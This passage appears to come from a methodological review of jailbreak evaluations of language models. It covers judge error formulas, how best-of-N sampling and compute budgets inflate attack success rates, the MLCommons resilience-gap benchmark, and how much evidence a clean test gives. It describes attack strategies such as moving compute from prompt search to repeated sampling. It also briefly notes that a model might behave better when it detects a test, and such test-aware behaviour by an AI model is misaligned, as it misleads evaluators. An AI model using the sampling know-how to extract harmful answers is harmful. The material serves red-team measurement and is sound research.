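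These results are compatible because a higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. If a request's chance of success rises from 0 to 2 per cent, the one-answer average barely changes, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rises from 0 to 63 per cent.

### How judge errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it calls harmful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it calls harmful. When the evaluators score one answer per request, the rate they should expect to measure is

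measured rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

If 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.33 labels 95 of the harmful answers and 297 of the 900 harmless ones as harmful. The measured success rate is therefore 39 per cent instead of 10 per cent, and about three quarters of the apparent successes are false.

This formula needs no independence between answers, but the two error rates must be right for the kind of answers being scored. In principle, evaluators can turn it round to recover the true rate:

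true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

When the FPR is high, small errors in estimating it change the corrected rate a lot. With a measured rate of 39.2 per cent and an FPR of 0.33, the correction gives the correct 10 per cent. An FPR estimate of 0.30 would give 14 per cent, and an estimate of 0.36 would give 5 per cent.

Two measured rates may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, but 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, the measured rates are 46 per cent and 60 per cent.

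Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely, because the judge has more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge has a false positive rate of only 2 per cent and scores 50 harmless answers to one request. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. An evaluator who counts a request as jailbroken after one accepted answer would report a success rate of about 64 per cent for an attack that never worked.

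Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge may get every plain refusal right but always misread the answers to a few odd requests. In the extreme case, where it misreads all the answers to 2 per cent of the requests and no others, the false success rate stays at 2 per cent however many answers it scores per request. Where a given test falls between this case and fully independent errors can't be determined from the error rate on single answers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge on the complete procedure, including the step that picks one success out of many answers.

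### Sampling more at the same cost

An attacker with more computation can search longer for a better prompt or sample more answers. Beyer and colleagues compared the two by counting arithmetic operations. The table shows how many 256-token answers can be sampled with the computation used by one optimisation step against Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | Answers for the cost of one step |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
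| BEAST | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 |

A GCG run of 250 steps therefore takes about as much compute as generating 23,000 answers. Sampling 50 answers at the end instead of one adds about 0.2 per cent to that compute.

Beyer and colleagues moved part of a fixed budget from searching for prompts to sampling answers. Across five attacks and four models, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points over the usual procedure, which takes one greedy answer at the end. In the best cases, the attacker matched the usual result with about a hundredth of the computation, though the saving in actual time depends on software that can generate many answers at once. It made little difference whether the answers all came from the final prompt, from the last few prompts or evenly from the whole search.

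The number of answers also changed which model looked safer. The table shows GCG's success rates on 100 HarmBench requests, with StrongREJECT as the judge.

| Model | 1 answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |

Gemma seems harder to jailbreak than Llama with one answer per request, but easier with 50. Differences of 7 or 8 points on 100 requests could be due to chance, but the paper's other set of GCG results, used earlier to compare the usual target with the entropy objective, shows the same reversal. If both rates are right, Gemma's harmful answers must be spread over more requests than Llama's.

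False positives might explain part of the benefit of sampling. Two people labelled 400 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had accepted. They agreed with 59 per cent of its verdicts on single greedy answers. Where the judge had accepted only one of many answers to a request, they agreed with 54 per cent, so nearly half of these borderline successes were false.

Beyer and colleagues argue that the judge's errors hardly affect the 50-answer rates, because most jailbroken requests had several accepted answers. Their correction lowers Gemma's rate from 73 to 70 per cent and Llama's from 65 to 62. But it assumes that the judge's errors on different answers to the same request are unrelated. If the judge misreads all of those answers for the same reason, the true rates could be well below the corrected ones.

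### Changing the budget of an attack

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported the success of two attacks on Vicuna-7B at different numbers of attempts. One was DeepInception, the science fiction attack from the previous section. The other, rewriting, has the model rephrase the request over several rounds. The table shows success on 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric.

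| Attack | Original procedure | Success | Changed procedure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 answer | 32% | 5 answers | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led DeepInception by 32 points under the original procedure and trailed it by 50 under the changed one. DeepInception's prompt stayed the same, so its rise came from extra answers. Rewriting's fall is harder to interpret, since the attack lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its answers. Even after the change, the two attacks didn't use the same amount of computation, because rewriting also uses the model to rephrase requests and check for refusals. Nobody repeated the runs, which covered only 50 requests, but an 82-point swing is too large to dismiss as noise.

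In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used no attack. They sent the same 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat unaltered and sampled 100 answers to each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the popular program Ollama. With one answer per request, none of their three judges had counted a success. With 100 answers, the check for refusal phrases counted a success on every request, the trained classifier on 80 per cent and the rubric judge on 50 per cent.

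Some of the accepted answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. Judge errors could account for the whole 50 per cent, because a judge that independently misjudges 0.7 per cent of harmless answers will accept at least one of 100 such answers about half the time. However, one of the researchers read the answers and found a success for about 42 per cent of the requests. This reading was informal and had no written criteria, so it supports the rubric judge's figure but does not confirm it.

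Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that safety training made harmful answers unlikely on this model without ruling them out. The chance of a harmful answer may be much lower on other models. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each unaltered request from the recovery-trained Llama 2, they got at least one success on only 9 per cent of requests. They used different requests and a different judge, so the training may not be the only reason for the difference.

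Evaluators should compare an attack with a baseline that gets the same number of chances. If an attack gets 50 answers per request, they should also sample 50 answers to each unaltered request, with the same settings and judge. Otherwise they can't tell how much of the success comes from the attack's prompts and how much from asking again.

### When two rates can be compared

In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing success rates. They treat each measured rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the probability that one sampled answer to a randomly chosen harmful request breaks a stated policy.

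The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying quantities would answer the question even if the evaluators knew both exactly. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is an accurate estimate of its underlying quantity.

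To meet the first condition, evaluators have to specify what counts as success, which population of requests they care about, what the attacker may do, and how to combine several attempts into one result.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison in a 2023 paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes only the sampling settings. Its reported success rate on Llama-2-13B-Chat was 89 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for GCG. But the new attack sampled 392 answers per request (8 with each of 49 settings) and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got one answer. If each answer had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful about 98 per cent of the time. So the two rates can't show which attack is better.

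Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repeated sampling without any attack. They sampled 50 answers to each of 160 requests at a temperature of 2.0, and the success rate was 83 per cent. An earlier study had compared 17 attacks on the same requests, giving each about 50 attempts, and the best reached 88 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

That result is a strong warning about baselines, but 83 per cent is probably too high as an estimate of harm. The two studies used different judges, and text sampled at such a high temperature is often incoherent. Many of the requests also weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The original study had found that Llama 2 complied with 31 per cent of the requests on the first try. Chouldechova and colleagues use this set as an example of poor measurement validity. They judged that answering one of its ten requests about political activities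 would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly wouldn't, and that the other seven were borderline.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. Attacks may succeed more often on fraud requests than on weapons requests because the model is less safe on fraud, or because the fraud requests are milder. The rates are comparable if the requests in each category reflect what real users ask, but the rates then describe harm in ordinary use.

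Giving two systems the same test doesn't always make their results comparable, because the judge may make different errors on each system. Results from different tests can sometimes be compared, as when a test for toxic language in Canada uses different material in English and French but both versions measure the same thing.

### Pairing each attack with the unaltered request

MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmarks for AI systems, builds the baseline into its test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe the design and its first results, published in October 2026. Each system receives 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, first as written and then as transformed by known jailbreak techniques. The same judge scores both sets of answers. The resilience gap is the difference between the shares of safe answers:

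resilience gap = safe share without attack − safe share under attack

Both conditions use the same requests, so differences in request difficulty can't explain the gap. The rate is the share of answers that count as successes, rather than the share of requests with at least one success. Trying more jailbreaks therefore doesn't automatically raise the rate, but the rate also doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

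The results cover eight open-weight systems and 11 attacks. The table shows the overall figures and four of the types of harm.

| Type of harm | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
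| All 11 types | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The rates under attack are similar across these types, but the baselines differ. Without the baseline, violent crimes would look like one of the safer types, although the attacks had the largest effect there. The baselines are also uncertain, because with 24 requests and eight systems, a baseline of 1.56 per cent is only 3 unsafe answers out of 192.

Three of the larger systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the transformed requests. The judge may also have failed to decode some of their answers. Maple and colleagues can't tell which happened.

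They report that the judge wrongly marked 37.9 per cent of the harmless answers as unsafe in a set labelled by people. This rate can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. With that FPR and the TPR of 83.6 per cent found on the same set, the formula above gives a measured unsafe rate of at least 37.9 per cent, even if every answer were safe, but the measured rates on the benchmark were 11 and 19 per cent. The labelled answers all came from jailbreak attempts on 15 requests, and may have included more answers that are hard to judge.

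A paired design removes some judge error but not all of it. If the TPR and FPR are the same in both conditions, then

measured gap = true gap × (TPR − FPR)

so a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.33 would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 6.2. If the judge makes more false positives under attack, for example because the answers are in strange formats, it can report a gap where none exists.

The rates also depend on how MLCommons chose the requests. The developers used the benchmark's own judge to find requests that at least 2 of 12 systems had answered unsafely but most had answered safely, and then selected from these by hand. This leaves room for attacks to raise the rate of unsafe answers, but the baseline doesn't estimate how often the systems fail in ordinary use. An earlier version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop to 7.57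 as progress, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

### What a low rate can establish

A low success rate is evidence of safety only to the extent that a less safe model would have done worse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much evidence a test with no harmful answers provides. She compares two hypotheses: that the model gives harmful answers at a worrying rate, or at half that rate. If the worrying rate is p, a clean result on n independent requests is

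[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n

times as likely under the lower rate as under the worrying one.

For AdvBench's 520 requests and a worrying rate of 1 per cent, this ratio is about 14, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate. If the worrying rate is 0.1 per cent, the ratio is only 1.3, and a clean result is almost no evidence either way. Reaching a ratio of 10 takes 458 requests at a worrying rate of 1 per cent and about 4,600 at 0.1 per cent. For harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000, a clean test with 100,000 requests gives a ratio below 2.

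The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, and AdvBench fits this assumption poorly. Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 of its requests to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse the next, so 520 similar requests provide less evidence than 520 independent ones. Kaur adds that the test requests must resemble those the model will receive in use, and that good performance must carry over to requests outside the test. She also notes that a model might behave better when it detects a test.

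A high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test of whether a model is safe. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is safe go up by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeded against 85 per cent of safe models, a failure would raise those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

A weak attack fails against almost every model, so a low success rate is little evidence of robustness until the evaluators have shown that the same attack works on a model they know to be vulnerable. GCG's low success rate against circuit breakers, for example, was partly due to the attack's objective.

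### What to report

Readers can interpret a success rate only if they know the steps that produced it. For an attack that minimises the target-token loss, a report should give:

- the final loss, and whether it is a sum or an average
- how often the model produced the target opening
- how often it refused
- how often the judge found harm with one answer and with k answers
- the same figures for the unaltered requests
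- the computation used
- confidence intervals

The table fills in this list for an invented attack on an invented model. The attacker runs GCG for 250 steps on each of 200 requests and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. The evaluators then sample 50 answers to each attack prompt and 50 to each unaltered request, at the same temperature and without stopping early. A person reads the accepted answers to each request until they find one that is really harmful. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals for the percentages.

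| | With the attack | Unaltered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loss, median | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Target opening in first answer | 84 of 200, 42% (35–49) | 0 of 200, 0% (0–2) |
| Refusal in first answer | 76 of 200, 38% (32–45) | 160 of 200, 80% (74–85) |
| First answer judged harmful | 50 of 200, 25% (20–31) | 16 of 200, 8% (5–13) |
| At least 1 of 50 judged harmful | 130 of 200, 65% (58–71) | 80 of 200, 40% (33–47) |
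| At least 1 of 50 confirmed by a person | 112 of 200, 56% (49–63) | 62 of 200, 31% (25–38) |
| Computation per request, in sampled answers | about 23,050 | 50 |

A median loss of 0.9 corresponds to a 41 per cent chance of the opening, close to the 42 per cent observed, so the search did what it was designed to do. But the judge rated only 25 per cent of first answers harmful. The attack made the model refuse less often without changing the share of its other first answers that the judge rated harmful, which was 40 per cent both with the attack (50 of 124) and without it (16 of 40).

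With 50 answers and a human check, the attack's advantage is 25 points. Because both conditions use the same requests, the evaluators can calculate a confidence interval from the requests where only one condition succeeded. If 57 requests produced a harmful answer only with the attack and 7 only without it, the interval runs from 18 to 32 points. It would be wider if each condition had used a different set of 200 requests. The interval accounts for chance differences between requests and answers, but not for a biased judge or an unrepresentative benchmark.

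The last row shows that the comparison still favours the attack, which used about 460 times as much computation as the baseline. If sampling 1,000 answers to each unaltered request raised the baseline's confirmed successes from 62 to 90, the attack's advantage would shrink from 25 percentage points to 11. The baseline would still use less than a twentieth of the attack's computation.
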